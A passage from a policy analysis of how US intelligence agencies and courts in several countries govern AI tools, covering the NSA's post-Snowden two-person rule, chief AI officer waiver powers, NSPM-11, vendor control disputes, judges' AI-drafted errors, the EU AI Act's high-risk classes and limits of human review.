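The NSA tried to tighten control over its own administrators after Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a systems administrator, leaked a large number of its documents in 2013. General Keith Alexander, then its director, introduced a two-person rule. Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018) describes the rule in general terms as requiring another employee's approval before anyone can access sensitive information.

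The rule was one of 40 measures that the agency called "Secure-the-Net". In June 2015 the agency told Congress that it had completed 34 of them. Congress asked the DoD Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, to check. The resulting report, *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), was secret until the Pentagon released a redacted version in 2017 in response to a freedom-of-information request, according to Government Executive (2017).

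The auditors chose seven measures that they thought mattered most for controlling people with privileged access, meaning more access than ordinary work requires:

| Measure | Finding in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Set up tiers of administrator access | Done |
| Count the system administrators | Done |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly done |
| Require a two-stage login for administrators | Partly done |
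| Monitor privileged users with software | Not done effectively |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not done effectively |
| Reduce the number of people who may move data on removable media | Not done effectively |

The auditors saw unlocked server racks and other sensitive equipment at three of the four sites they visited. The agency also had no guidance on managing the keys. So even if two people entered a room together, as the rule required, one of them could still reach a server that should have been locked.

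The NSA's attempt to reduce its number of privileged users went wrong at the start because the agency didn't know how many it had. Staff had kept the list by hand in a spreadsheet, which they could no longer produce. After the leak, the agency withdrew privileged access from some users and made them apply to get it back. The DoD Inspector General found that the agency then reported a reduction when it had only established a baseline, and the number of privileged users rose afterwards. Much the same happened with removable media. Officials had an unsupported estimate of how many people had permission to use it. They received fewer applications than that, counted the difference as a cut and declared the measure complete. The number of people with permission then rose for the next 12 months.

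In its reply, the NSA called its progress in so short a time "a good news story". It said that it had acted urgently and that no plan could eliminate the risk from insiders. The auditors accepted both points but stood by their findings. The results show that the agency's reports of completion weren't reliable, but not how well it carried out the whole programme, because the auditors examined only seven measures, chosen for their high risk, and didn't pick the four sites as a statistical sample.

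In 2018, five years after the leak, the NSA's inspector general reported that the agency had still not properly implemented two-person controls on data centres and equipment rooms. At the end of March that year, 699 of the inspector general's recommendations were open and 76% of those were overdue, though Nextgov notes that many probably had nothing to do with information security. The NSA may well have fixed the two-person controls since.

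Even a perfectly enforced rule for server rooms wouldn't stop Webb, because he lowers the threshold from his desk. The software has to hold each change to a setting until a second person approves it, and Webb must not be able to appoint that person or turn the requirement off. The NSA's experience also suggests starting with a reliable list of everyone who has administrative powers. Without one, an agency can't tell whether its second approver is independent.

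### A chief AI officer with two jobs

ICD 505 puts a chief AI officer above the administrators in each intelligence agency, and another for the whole intelligence community. The agency's officer should be a senior official who understands the technology and the protection of civil liberties. This officer oversees each AI system from development or purchase until the agency retires it, and handles unexpected, inaccurate or biased output.

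ODNI supports this oversight with four main tools:

- **Registry.** The community's chief AI officer designates a central registry of models, and agencies must then document and register every model they use. Other agencies can search it, apart from entries that are exempt for secrecy.
- **Audits.** Each agency must audit its AI systems periodically for performance and compliance. The directive sets no interval, and the agency's own staff check the results.
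- **Notice of changes.** An agency must give the community's officer at least 30 days' notice of an expected change that could seriously disrupt another agency's operations or degrade a function assigned to it. It must report unexpected changes of this kind as soon as practicable.
- **Waivers.** An agency may waive minimum safeguards but must normally report the waiver within three days. The community's officer then makes it available to ODNI's civil liberties officer.

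Webb's new threshold would probably not require notice, because it mainly affects his own agency. The notice rule also doesn't give anyone a veto, and agencies report waivers only after granting them. However, ICD 505 requires staff to get the chief AI officer's approval before they attack their agency's own AI with malicious techniques, for example to test it.

The community's chief AI officer must also "accelerate and increase" the use of responsible AI. The Biden administration's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) described the double role of agencies' chief AI officers in more detail. They had to remove barriers to AI, promote its benefits inside and outside the agency, and make sure the agency followed the rules. They could waive safeguards for up to a year at a time. They or their appointee also chaired the board that governed the agency's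 use of AI.

The framework required each high-impact system to be evaluated, where practicable, by a reviewer who had not been directly involved in developing it. But it named the chief AI officer as a possible reviewer. The officer could therefore promote a system, evaluate it, submit the evaluation to a board he chaired and waive a safeguard that hindered the system's use, although an agency would not give a payments clerk the same combination of powers over an invoice.

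There are good reasons for giving one person both jobs. An officer who helps choose and introduce the tools will know more about them than a separate inspector who hears of them later. He can build in safeguards before the agency signs a contract, and he has an interest in avoiding a scandal that would set adoption back for years. But agencies can count the tools they introduce more easily than the mistakes they prevent, and an officer whose superiors are asking for faster adoption will find it hard to refuse a waiver.

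The framework partly offset this conflict. The officer could not delegate the power to grant waivers, had to give written reasons, and had to report each waiver to the head of the department and the president's national security adviser within three days. Privacy and civil liberties officials reported separately to the head or deputy head of the agency. Departments also had to publish the number of waivers every year.

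In September 2026 the Department of Homeland Security, which has its own intelligence units, revised its AI directive to let its chief AI officer waive any requirement, including a prohibition on a particular use. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the officer must coordinate with relevant officials and document the technical and operational reasons, and can't authorise anything contrary to law, regulation or government-wide policy.

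Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that waivers need no independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, no notice to Congress or the public and no end date. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," he told FedScoop in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*. Coordination with "relevant officials" doesn't resolve his objection to waivers, because the officials whom the officer consults may have no power to block one.

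The chief AI officer's waiver power could soon matter. The directive still prohibits improper large-scale monitoring of individuals. In September, the department's immigration enforcement agency awarded a $125 million contract for services that would let it monitor a million people. The agency told FedScoop that it would check any use of AI under the contract against the directive. If the check found a conflict, the officer could waive the prohibition unless a law or wider policy prevented it.

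An officer responsible for adopting AI can reasonably handle the registry, testing and daily compliance work. But waivers let the officer remove the limits on his own programme. Requiring the privacy officer's signature as well would apply the two-person rule where it is most needed.

### What replaced the 2024 rules

The 2024 framework accompanied National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), President Biden's policy on AI in national security. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which replaced NSM-25 "and associated guidance".

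| | 2024 framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Nine, including tracking people solely because they exercise constitutional rights | Censorship, embedding ideological bias, and unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| Checks before use | Risk assessment and realistic testing for high-impact uses, with independent evaluation where practicable | Testing of all systems, with methods to follow in later guidance |
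| Who is accountable | Staff and officials whom each agency identifies, with a chief AI officer to oversee compliance | Commanders, directors and agency heads, through the chain of command |
| Exceptions | Renewable one-year waivers of safeguards | Exceptions of up to a year for contracts with vendors that breach the policy |
| Control by vendors | No general ban on remote shutdown | No power to disable or materially modify a system without federal knowledge and approval |

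One of the framework's nine prohibitions barred agencies from distributing analysis based solely on AI output without warning the reader. The framework was formally still in force in April 2026, when the CIA announced that it had generated a report with AI. If Semafor was right that no human took part, readers of that report should have received a warning. NSPM-11 contains no such rule. ICD 505 still requires a notice about AI, but with broad exceptions.

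The White House *Fact Sheet* called NSM-25 outdated and argued that it burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and made the armed forces dependent on single vendors. The administration wants agencies to quickly get the most advanced models from several companies, because rivals such as China are doing the same without much regard for civil liberties. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* welcomed the memorandum on behalf of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

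The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objects that the memorandum gives agencies little guidance on protecting rights. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) points out that the old framework contained concrete prohibitions and procedures that NSPM-11 lacks. EPIC also criticises the memorandum for referring to the privacy of "American citizens", since privacy law and the Constitution also protect many noncitizens. The memorandum can't remove those protections, and it requires agencies to follow applicable law. But an official who relied on its wording alone could overlook the protections of permanent residents, who count as U.S. persons under the surveillance rules.

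Commentators disagree about how much has changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) argues that policy has shifted decisively from putting governance first to putting speed first. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official under Biden, sees more continuity than change. His essay appears with Nguyen's in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. He supports making commanders accountable for AI but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry the policy out. Horowitz is right about the principles, since both administrations wanted humans to remain responsible. But his point doesn't extend to procedures, because a principle of accountability wouldn't have required anyone to test Webb's threshold before he changed it.

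Separating roles within a single chain of command is also a weak safeguard. If Webb and the person who approves his changes report to the same director, the director can order one to make a change and the other to approve it. NSPM-11 makes the director answerable for the result, which may discourage abuse, but somebody outside the chain has to discover the abuse before the director can be held to account.

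Much therefore depends on the detailed rules for governing AI in national security systems, which the White House told the Office of Management and Budget and the Committee on National Security Systems to issue by 3 September, 90 days after the signing. The rules were to follow those for civilian agencies as closely as appropriate and to include reporting requirements. The committee sets security policy for the government's most sensitive computer systems, and a companion directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), covers its structure.

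It is unclear whether the committee and the budget office met the deadline. There was no obvious public sign of the policy by early December, but they could have sent it to agencies without publishing it. If they haven't issued it, intelligence agencies have lost the 2024 safeguards without an equally specific replacement, except where their own rules still apply. ICD 505 doesn't fully replace the lost safeguards, because it took its minimum safeguards from NSM-25 and the framework. Unless the community's chief AI officer has kept those minimum safeguards in separate guidance, an agency might conclude that it no longer needs a waiver to skip them.

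### Vendors that can change or refuse

When an agency uses a commercial model, the company may be able to replace the version, add a filter or close the account. Webb doesn't control these administrative powers and may not see when someone uses them. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can block, disable, degrade or materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

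For updates, this amounts to a two-person rule. The company proposes a new version, and the agency can test it before accepting. The drawback is that a fix for a security flaw may have to wait for approval. The memorandum also doesn't specify which official approves a change, so Webb may be able to accept an update without anyone else in the agency checking it.

Companies that resell another developer's model can add their own standing instructions, called system prompts. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) describes federal purchasing rules that may require these vendors to disclose their system prompts, filters and other controls. The rules aim to prevent ideological bias, but the disclosure would also help a tester find out why a model omits certain reports. The rules don't bind national security systems, although agencies are encouraged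 to apply them there where practicable.

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about what a customer may do with a model and who can switch it off. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors.

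Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, argues in his essay that NSPM-11 settles who controls a deployed system but not who decides which uses are lawful. He lists the company, the executive branch, the courts and Congress as candidates.

Agencies must now end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, takes this to cover companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, but the memorandum's text is less clear. A remote off switch plainly gives a company the power to prevent use, while a contract in which the agency promises not to conduct mass surveillance gives it only a legal claim. A model trained to refuse certain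 requests is harder to classify, because it blocks some uses but the agency accepted it that way.

The government has a strong case against letting vendors shut down models remotely. A company that cut off a model during an operation could endanger people, and it would usually lack the classified information needed to judge whether the operation was proper. Officials also answer to courts and voters in a way that company managers don't.

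Limits agreed in advance are easier to defend. A vendor knows where its model fails, which is a good reason to keep the model out of weapons. "Lawful" can also be a loose standard for surveillance, because government lawyers often interpret the law in secret long before a court does. But a vendor can't enforce a limit if it can't see how the agency uses the model, and the agency can buy from a competitor. By May 2026, according to the White House, the Pentagon had agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, so a refusal by one would have limited effect.

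Nguyen wants Congress to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into the defence and intelligence bills, along with the memorandum's rules on testing and accountability. For the ban to settle the dispute, Congress would have to define which uses of AI are unlawful. If the law only repeated the word "unlawful", the agencies would be the first to interpret it. Anthropic has asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its challenge to the supply-chain designation, The Vanguard USA reported in October.

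## How courts divide the work between judges, clerks and technical staff

A court can assign different people to use an AI tool, review its results and run the system. But the last reviewer is usually the judge, and nobody checks her work until a party objects or appeals. The head of an intelligence agency can order an analyst to drop a search or an administrator to change a setting, but nobody in a court has that power over a judge who is deciding a case.

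### Who holds which role

"Clerk" can mean two different jobs. A law clerk, often a recent graduate, researches and drafts for one judge. A clerk of court runs the office that receives the parties' documents and publishes the judge's orders. The table shows who holds each role in four tasks:

| Task | Who uses the tool | Who reviews the result | Who runs the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching a motion | Law clerk | Judge | Court's IT office and the vendor |
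| Building a timeline before a hearing | Judge | Nobody, or the other judges on a panel | Court's IT office and the vendor |
| Checking that an appeal meets the filing rules | Staff of the clerk of court | Clerk of court | Court's IT office and the vendor |
| Drafting an order for the judge to sign | A party's lawyer | Judge | The law firm's IT office and the vendor |

The US federal appeals courts for the Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits use AI to check tens of thousands of filings against their technical rules, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. Jeffrey Sutton, a Sixth Circuit judge, said the software flags a defect and the clerk's office asks the party to file again, but the software doesn't reject the appeal. This division is sensible because a party can respond to a false alarm by refiling,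 but could lose its appeal if the rejection were automatic.

The Ninth Circuit also uses AI to turn handwritten appeals into readable text. People without lawyers filed 49% of its appeals last year, and many of them wrote by hand. The judge also needs the handwritten original. If the software misreads a word, she may take the mistake for the appellant's own argument.

A judge may also sign an order that a party's lawyer drafted. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a California appeal court reprimanded a trial judge for signing an order without checking the citations the parties had submitted. Yvonne Campos, a San Diego judge, told a conference that the decision put judges on notice that they now risk discipline if they sign AI-generated work without checking it.

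### Two orders that reached the docket too early

Neals and Wingate, the two federal judges whose staff used AI in 2025, explained the errors in letters that October after Senator Chuck Grassley questioned them. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, Wingate's order had paused a Mississippi law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. Neals's opinion concerned a securities lawsuit against the company CorMedix. The details below come from the letters by Neals (2025) and Wingate (2025):

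| | Neals, New Jersey | Wingate, Mississippi |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the document | 30 June 2025 | 20 July 2025 |
| Who used AI | A law school intern | A law clerk |
| Tool and task | ChatGPT, for legal research | Perplexity, to synthesise public information on the docket as a basis for a draft |
| Step skipped | The usual review of the draft, including citation checks | The same |
| Who raised the errors | Defence lawyers, by letter on 22 July | The defendants, by motion |
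| What the judge did with it | Removed it from the public docket and later mentioned it in a footnote to the final opinion | Removed it and issued a replacement on 23 July |
| Changes in chambers | A written ban on generative AI for research and drafting, and a stricter review policy | Review by a second law clerk, and a printout of every cited case attached to the final draft |

Both judges said, in nearly the same words, that drafts normally went through several levels of review, but that this one was an early draft that nobody should have put on the docket, the court's official record of the case. Wingate called the root cause "a lapse in human oversight". Neither judge said who had posted the draft or whether he had read it himself.

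The drafts in these cases never went through the review process. A second law clerk may well catch an invented case in a draft that is reviewed, but a longer review is just as easy to skip. It would be more direct to have the docketing software block an order from being posted until the judge has approved that exact version. The lock on search terms works in a similar way, stopping an analyst from editing a request after her supervisor has approved it.

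Neals wrote that his chambers already had the ban before the error and that he had communicated it orally, although Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) presents it as his response to the error. The article also reports that other judges and law professors thought courts would gain more by embracing the technology. The intern broke both the chambers' ban and a law school rule. The case therefore shows that a ban needs to be backed by a check, but it doesn't show that permission would have worked better. An intern with permission to use ChatGPT could have copied the same false quotations, and they would still have gone uncaught because the review was skipped.

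The ban's exact scope is also unclear. Neals exempts ordinary research tools with built-in, unavoidable AI. The citation checker that both chambers use contains AI too, so both judges have their law clerks verify its results.

Grassley wanted the judges to put the original orders back on the docket so that the public could see what had happened. Wingate refused because he feared that someone, perhaps a litigant without a lawyer, would cite the flawed text as law. A prominent "withdrawn" label would have addressed most of that concern. His original order is still available as an exhibit to a later motion, but readers have to know where to look.

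### Why nobody may look over a judge's shoulder

Judicial independence means that judges decide cases without pressure from the government, the parties or more senior judges. The 2025 guidelines for American judges in EDRM's *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* start from this principle. Judicial independence rules out pre-approval of searches like the FBI's, because a supervisor who could refuse a judge's search could keep her from finding a precedent. An appeal court can overturn her ruling, but only after she has made it and a party has appealed, and the court gives its own reasons.

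The Judicial Council of California's *AI Task Force Workstreams* (2025) presents a model policy that applies to court staff for any use of generative AI, but to judges only for tasks outside their adjudicative role. If a court adopts the model and bans chatbots, a law clerk may not ask one about a pending case, but the policy doesn't stop the judge from doing so. Clough (2025) reports in *California Courts Set AI Rules Allowing Flexibility For Judges* that the council approved its rules on 18 July 2025 and let each court choose between allowing the technology and banning it.

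Law360's *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff* (2025) describes an interim New York policy that restricts both judges and staff to approved AI tools. Such a restriction can be compatible with judicial independence. A court administration that keeps an insecure chatbot off its computers controls where confidential documents go, much as it controls who has a key to the archive. This doesn't influence the outcome of any case unless the approved tool is slanted or the judge has no other way to do her research.

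Usage logs are more sensitive. Suppose a judge hears a tax case against the government and asks a tool for the taxpayer's strongest arguments, then for the weaknesses in the government's reply. Anyone who reads the log can guess which way she is leaning weeks before she rules. If the justice ministry runs the system, that reader may work for the government, which is a party to the case.

In England and Wales, the Judicial Office, which is part of the Ministry of Justice, bought 300 Copilot licences in July 2025 for senior judges with management duties. *Courts*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, gives the figure (Sackman, 2025). The purchase means that judicial independence now depends partly on access settings, and judges should know who can change them. It doesn't show that any official can read what the judges type.

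European law restricts outside inspection of judicial work. The EU's data protection regulation gives data protection authorities no power to supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity. Under the EU's AI Act, the authorities that monitor AI products must not interfere with judges' work in that capacity. France makes it a crime to reuse judges' names from published decisions to analyse or predict how they decide.

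The 2022 opinion on AI from China's Supreme People's Court encourages courts to use software that warns when a judgment deviates from similar cases and looks for irregular conduct by judges. Such warnings can expose bribery or a careless mistake. They can also discourage a judge from departing from the usual result when the facts call for it, especially if her superiors see the warning before she rules.

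A log that nobody may open is of little use after a leak or a credible complaint. A workable compromise is to let technical staff see how often judges use a tool, what it costs and where it fails, but not the questions judges ask it. Opening the questions could require two judges from a disciplinary body to agree, normally after the ruling, and the system would record their decision. The judiciary would have to hold the log itself, since judges cannot easily verify a promise by the ministry or the vendor not to look.

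Few courts are equipped for that. Xavier Rodriguez, the Texas judge, says the US federal courts in effect have 94 independent IT departments and no common standards for AI, according to MLex's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Ho and Martin (2026) propose a secure environment, controlled by the judiciary, where judges can test the most advanced models. That would keep ministries and vendors out of the administrator's role and save 94 departments from each doing the same work. But one central office could then change the AI results that every judge in the country sees, so it would need the same limits as Webb, the administrator who lowered the face-match threshold.

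### Which court tools the EU considers high-risk

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets courts use AI but imposes duties on the companies that provide "high-risk" systems and the institutions that use them. These systems include tools meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, states that AI may support judges but that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". Tools for purely ancillary tasks that don't affect individual cases, such as anonymising judgments, are not classed as high-risk.

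Article 6(3) exempts some tools that would otherwise be high-risk. A provider can use the exemption if its tool doesn't materially influence a decision and only

- performs a narrow procedural task,
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed,
- detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing a person's assessment, or
- prepares for an assessment.

A tool that profiles people can't use the exemption at all, so a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend would be high-risk when a judge uses it. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* applies these rules to typical court software:

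| Tool | Classification |
|---|---|
| Drafts the reasoning or decision from the case file | High-risk |
| Drafts decisions in small claims from templates | High-risk |
| Analyses the facts and selects the relevant laws and precedents | High-risk |
| Recommends whether a claim is admissible, beyond technical checks | High-risk |
| Sorts incoming claims by type, such as contract or inheritance | Exempt |
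| Improves the style of a judgment that the judge has written | Exempt |
| Compares the judge's draft with the file and lists facts it doesn't address | Exempt |
| Searches case law by keyword or area of law | Not high-risk |
| Transcribes a hearing | Not high-risk |
| Builds a chronology from the evidence without evaluating it | Not high-risk |
| Assigns cases by workload and specialisation | Not high-risk |

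A vendor can't avoid the high-risk class by selling a tool in parts. In one of the Commission's examples, software groups similar claims by their facts, finds earlier decisions and suggests text for the ruling. The grouping alone could be exempt as preparation, but the Commission would assess all three functions together and classify the whole as high-risk. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that promising a judge will check the output doesn't change the class either, because the class depends on what the tool is for.

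These distinctions would be harder to apply in a judge's chambers than they are to set out on paper. The Commission treats building a chronology as merely organising the file, but a language model that builds one has to choose which events matter. In the smuggling case, a model turned a doubtful face match into a meeting at the port. A judge could receive that invented meeting as a dated entry in a chronology, from a tool the Act barely regulates. Transcription raises the same problem. The Commission accepts that errors in a transcript may affect fundamental rights, but says the tool's purpose is still only to record.

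It is sometimes unclear whether a tool only improves work the judge has already completed. Rodriguez sometimes decides a case first and then has a tool draft the ruling. In Europe, the vendor might claim that this only improves completed work, but the argument is weak because the judge has not yet written the judgment and the tool would be supplying the reasons. The argument is much stronger for the English practice of letting a tool suggest edits for an anonymised version of a finished judgment.

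A tool's risk class also depends on its intended users. The law firm Cuatrecasas (2026) notes that the Commission excludes lawyers' tools from the high-risk category because lawyers don't act on behalf of a court. Software that drafts legal arguments can therefore be high-risk when a vendor sells it to judges but not when it sells it to lawyers. This distinction is defensible because only the judge's text binds people.

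The Act is built around a system's intended purpose, so it fits general chatbots poorly, since their makers don't sell them as tools for judging. If a court officially adopts one to draft judgments, the court may take over the provider's duties, because the Act treats anyone who gives a system a new high-risk purpose as its provider. The Act's duties are much harder to enforce when a judge quietly uses her private account.

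All these examples follow the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), and courts may disagree with them. The guidelines state that they aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) predicted that the final version would appear by the end of the year.

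### Oversight, logs and the two-person check

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk tools so that people can oversee them. The people overseeing a tool must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, reject or reverse that output, and stop the tool. Under Article 26, the court that uses the tool must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

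Judges have plenty of authority over a drafting tool, but they are more likely to lack training, if American experience is a guide. In the survey by Jaitley and colleagues, 61% of the federal judges who answered either hadn't been offered AI training by their court administration or weren't sure whether they had.

High-risk tools must record events automatically. The provider and the court must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Six months is short for litigation, because an appeal may begin after the court has deleted the log of how the judge used the tool. The general logging rule also doesn't require anyone to record why a judge accepted or rejected a suggestion. But a court must tell people when it uses a high-risk tool to help decide cases about them.

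The Act's strictest rule on separate roles covers remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, as in the face search on the port picture in the smuggling case. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must verify it separately, and the log must identify them.

A second check helps most when the two reviewers work separately. If each wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only one in a hundred. But a dark picture showing half a face may mislead both reviewers in the same way, and then the second check will add little. It will add even less if the second reviewer has already seen the first one's answer.

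Under a large exception to the rule, EU or national law can drop the two-person check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Governments most want to identify people at a distance in these fields, so the rule could give a suspect less protection than a visitor to a stadium.

Judges also supervise police use of these tools. The EU AI Act generally forbids police to use live facial recognition in public places. National law may allow narrow exceptions, such as a search for a kidnapping victim, but a judge or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand. In an emergency, police may start first but must request approval within 24 hours. The approving judge doesn't need to operate the software and has no case to solve, so she is further removed from the search than an FBI supervisor is from an analyst's search.

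The Act mostly doesn't apply to intelligence agencies because it exempts systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a private company operates them. If customs officers later use an exempt face-matching tool to investigate ordinary smuggling, the Act covers that use. A harder case arises when an intelligence service gives a prosecutor a lead that it produced with an exempt tool. The exemption doesn't make the lead reliable, so the trial court has to test it under its own rules of evidence.

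The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), systems classified by use, which include court tools, now have until 2 December 2027. A European court can therefore introduce a drafting tool today without meeting the Act's requirements on oversight and logs, although national law and data protection law still apply. Buying a tool that can't meet the Act's requirements would be unwise, since the court might have to replace it within a year or so.

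### What other countries tell their judges

Outside the EU, most of the rules are about judges and their staff rather than products. They agree that a human must decide, but differ on disclosure:

| Rules | Who may use what | Who checks | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal courts, interim guidance, July 2025 | Judges and staff may use and experiment with AI but shouldn't delegate core judicial functions to it | Users verify all output, and they and whoever approved the use are accountable | Users consider whether to disclose, and to whom |
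| England and Wales, guidance of October 2025 | Judges and staff may use AI for summaries and administrative work, but the guidance advises against legal research and analysis | The judge, who must read the underlying documents | No general duty |
| Brazil, National Council of Justice, Resolution 615 of 2025 | Judges and staff may use AI as an aid, preferably with tools that their court provides | The judge, with audits and monitoring by the judiciary | A mention in the ruling is optional, but the court's system must record the use automatically |
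| Colombia, Constitutional Court, judgment T-323 of 2024 | Judges may use AI as support but not to replace their reasoning | The judge | The use of AI and what it contributed |
| China, Supreme People's Court, opinion of 2022 | Judges may choose whether to use AI and may stop at any time | The judge, who remains responsible for the decision | Each system's functions and limits, in plain language |
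| UNESCO guidelines for courts and tribunals, 2025 | Judges and court bodies may use AI that respects human rights, with humans making the decisions | Court bodies assess the tools, and judges verify the output | When and how courts use AI |

The American guidance is the loosest of the national rules. In a letter to the Senate, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), which supports the federal judiciary, described it as "general, non-technical suggestions" for use while a task force works on something permanent. The guidance also encourages courts to consider defining which tasks their approved tools may perform. The judiciary hasn't published it, so the public knows it mainly through this letter, which was a response to the scandal over Neals and Wingate. InternetUA reports that Sidney Thomas, the appeals judge who leads the 24-member task force, said in September 2026 that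 it had prepared 30 recommendations and would probably present more within a year.

For now, each federal district is responsible for its own AI policy, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026), and individual judges add their own. Steele's *'Read The Cases'* (2026) reports that one federal judge in Connecticut bars his law clerks from using generative AI for legal research and his interns from using it at all. In the survey by Jaitley and colleagues, a third of the judges permitted AI in chambers, 18% discouraged it, 20% formally prohibited it and 24% had no official policy.

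The judges' comments suggest they agree more than one would think from those figures. Some who "prohibit" AI let their clerks use it for research in Westlaw, a legal database, and some who "permit" it forbid it for drafting. Many seem to follow roughly the same rule, that judges and clerks may use AI to find the law but not to write the opinion. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary gives English judges nearly the opposite advice on research, although it is thinking mainly of public chatbots, which don't draw on an authoritative database.

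Several supervising judges in the survey couldn't say whether their staff used AI, and Jaitley and colleagues think that judges are more likely to underestimate such use than to overestimate it. A judge who doesn't know that a draft came from a chatbot has no reason to look for the mistakes that chatbots typically make. The English guidance deals with this better because it directs judges to discuss AI use with their staff. If the staff use a government laptop, the judge should also make sure that a court service manager has approved the tool.

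Because Indiana's counties differ so much in staff and caseload, a committee wrote model policies for each trial court to adapt, the Indiana Court Times (2026) reports. This preserves local independence, but a lawyer who works in three counties may have to learn three sets of rules.

Colombia's rule grew out of a case in Cartagena, where a judge was hearing an appeal about an insurer's duty to pay for an autistic child's treatment. In January 2023 he put questions to ChatGPT and copied the answers into his ruling in favour of the child. The Constitutional Court found no breach of due process because he had reached his decision before he consulted the chatbot. It could check that order only because he had disclosed what he had done. The court then told the body that runs Colombia's judiciary to write guidelines, which followed in December 2024.

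English judges, by contrast, don't generally have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. There is a good argument for this, since judges don't list the textbooks they opened or the colleagues they talked to, and their published reasons have to justify the decision without that information. A notice about AI in every ruling might also invite appeals over trivial uses, such as correcting punctuation. But an invented quotation can look exactly like a real one, and a party who knows that AI helped with the research has a better idea of where to check for errors.

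In August, Sarah Smith, a state judge in Illinois, issued a standing order in which she explains how she uses AI, for example to edit her writing and summarise material, and promises that she never delegates decisions to it. She told the National Law Review, in *Illinois Judge's Standing Order on AI Use Marks a Shift*, that it would be unfair to demand disclosure from lawyers and not from herself. Parties can learn from the order what she might do with AI, but not whether she used it in their case.

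With Brazil's automatic record, a court could answer that question without putting a notice in every judgment. The record is also more reliable than a judge's memory, as long as she uses the court's own tools. The system does not record her use of a private chatbot on her phone unless she reports it.

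## How often human reviewers catch the machine's errors

ODNI's directive on AI, the EU's AI Act and the courts' own guidance all rely on a person to notice when the machine is wrong. That person may accept a wrong output because of automation bias, or reject a correct one because of algorithm aversion.

Accepting a machine's wrong answer or rejecting its correct one can be deadly. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe two accidents in 2003 in which a Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. The established practice was to default to the automatic settings. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the crew had rejected the ship's combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

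A reviewer's catch rate is the share of wrong outputs she corrects, and her false-rejection rate is the share of right outputs she rejects. An agency needs to know both, because she could catch every error by rejecting everything.

### What a reviewer needs

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberate activity to reduce an AI system's risks, and judge it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. To spot a problem, the reviewer must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. Addressing the problem requires both the ability to act and an action that would work in the circumstances.

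To catch and correct an AI tool's errors, a judge or an analyst's supervisor needs time, knowledge, the authority to reject the output, and information that the tool didn't supply. When the AI summary reported a planned meeting in Rotterdam as having taken place, Pruitt could catch the error only by opening the informant's report. She also had to know that models make this kind of mistake, have a few minutes to look, and be free to send the draft back. If each of these four conditions holds for nine outputs in ten, independently of the others, all four hold for about 66% of outputs (0.9⁴).

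Someone should have authority over the tool itself as well as its individual outputs. Arthur Sidney, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, argues in FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* that somebody must have the power to suspend the whole system. Otherwise Pruitt may correct the same fault every day without stopping the tool from producing it.

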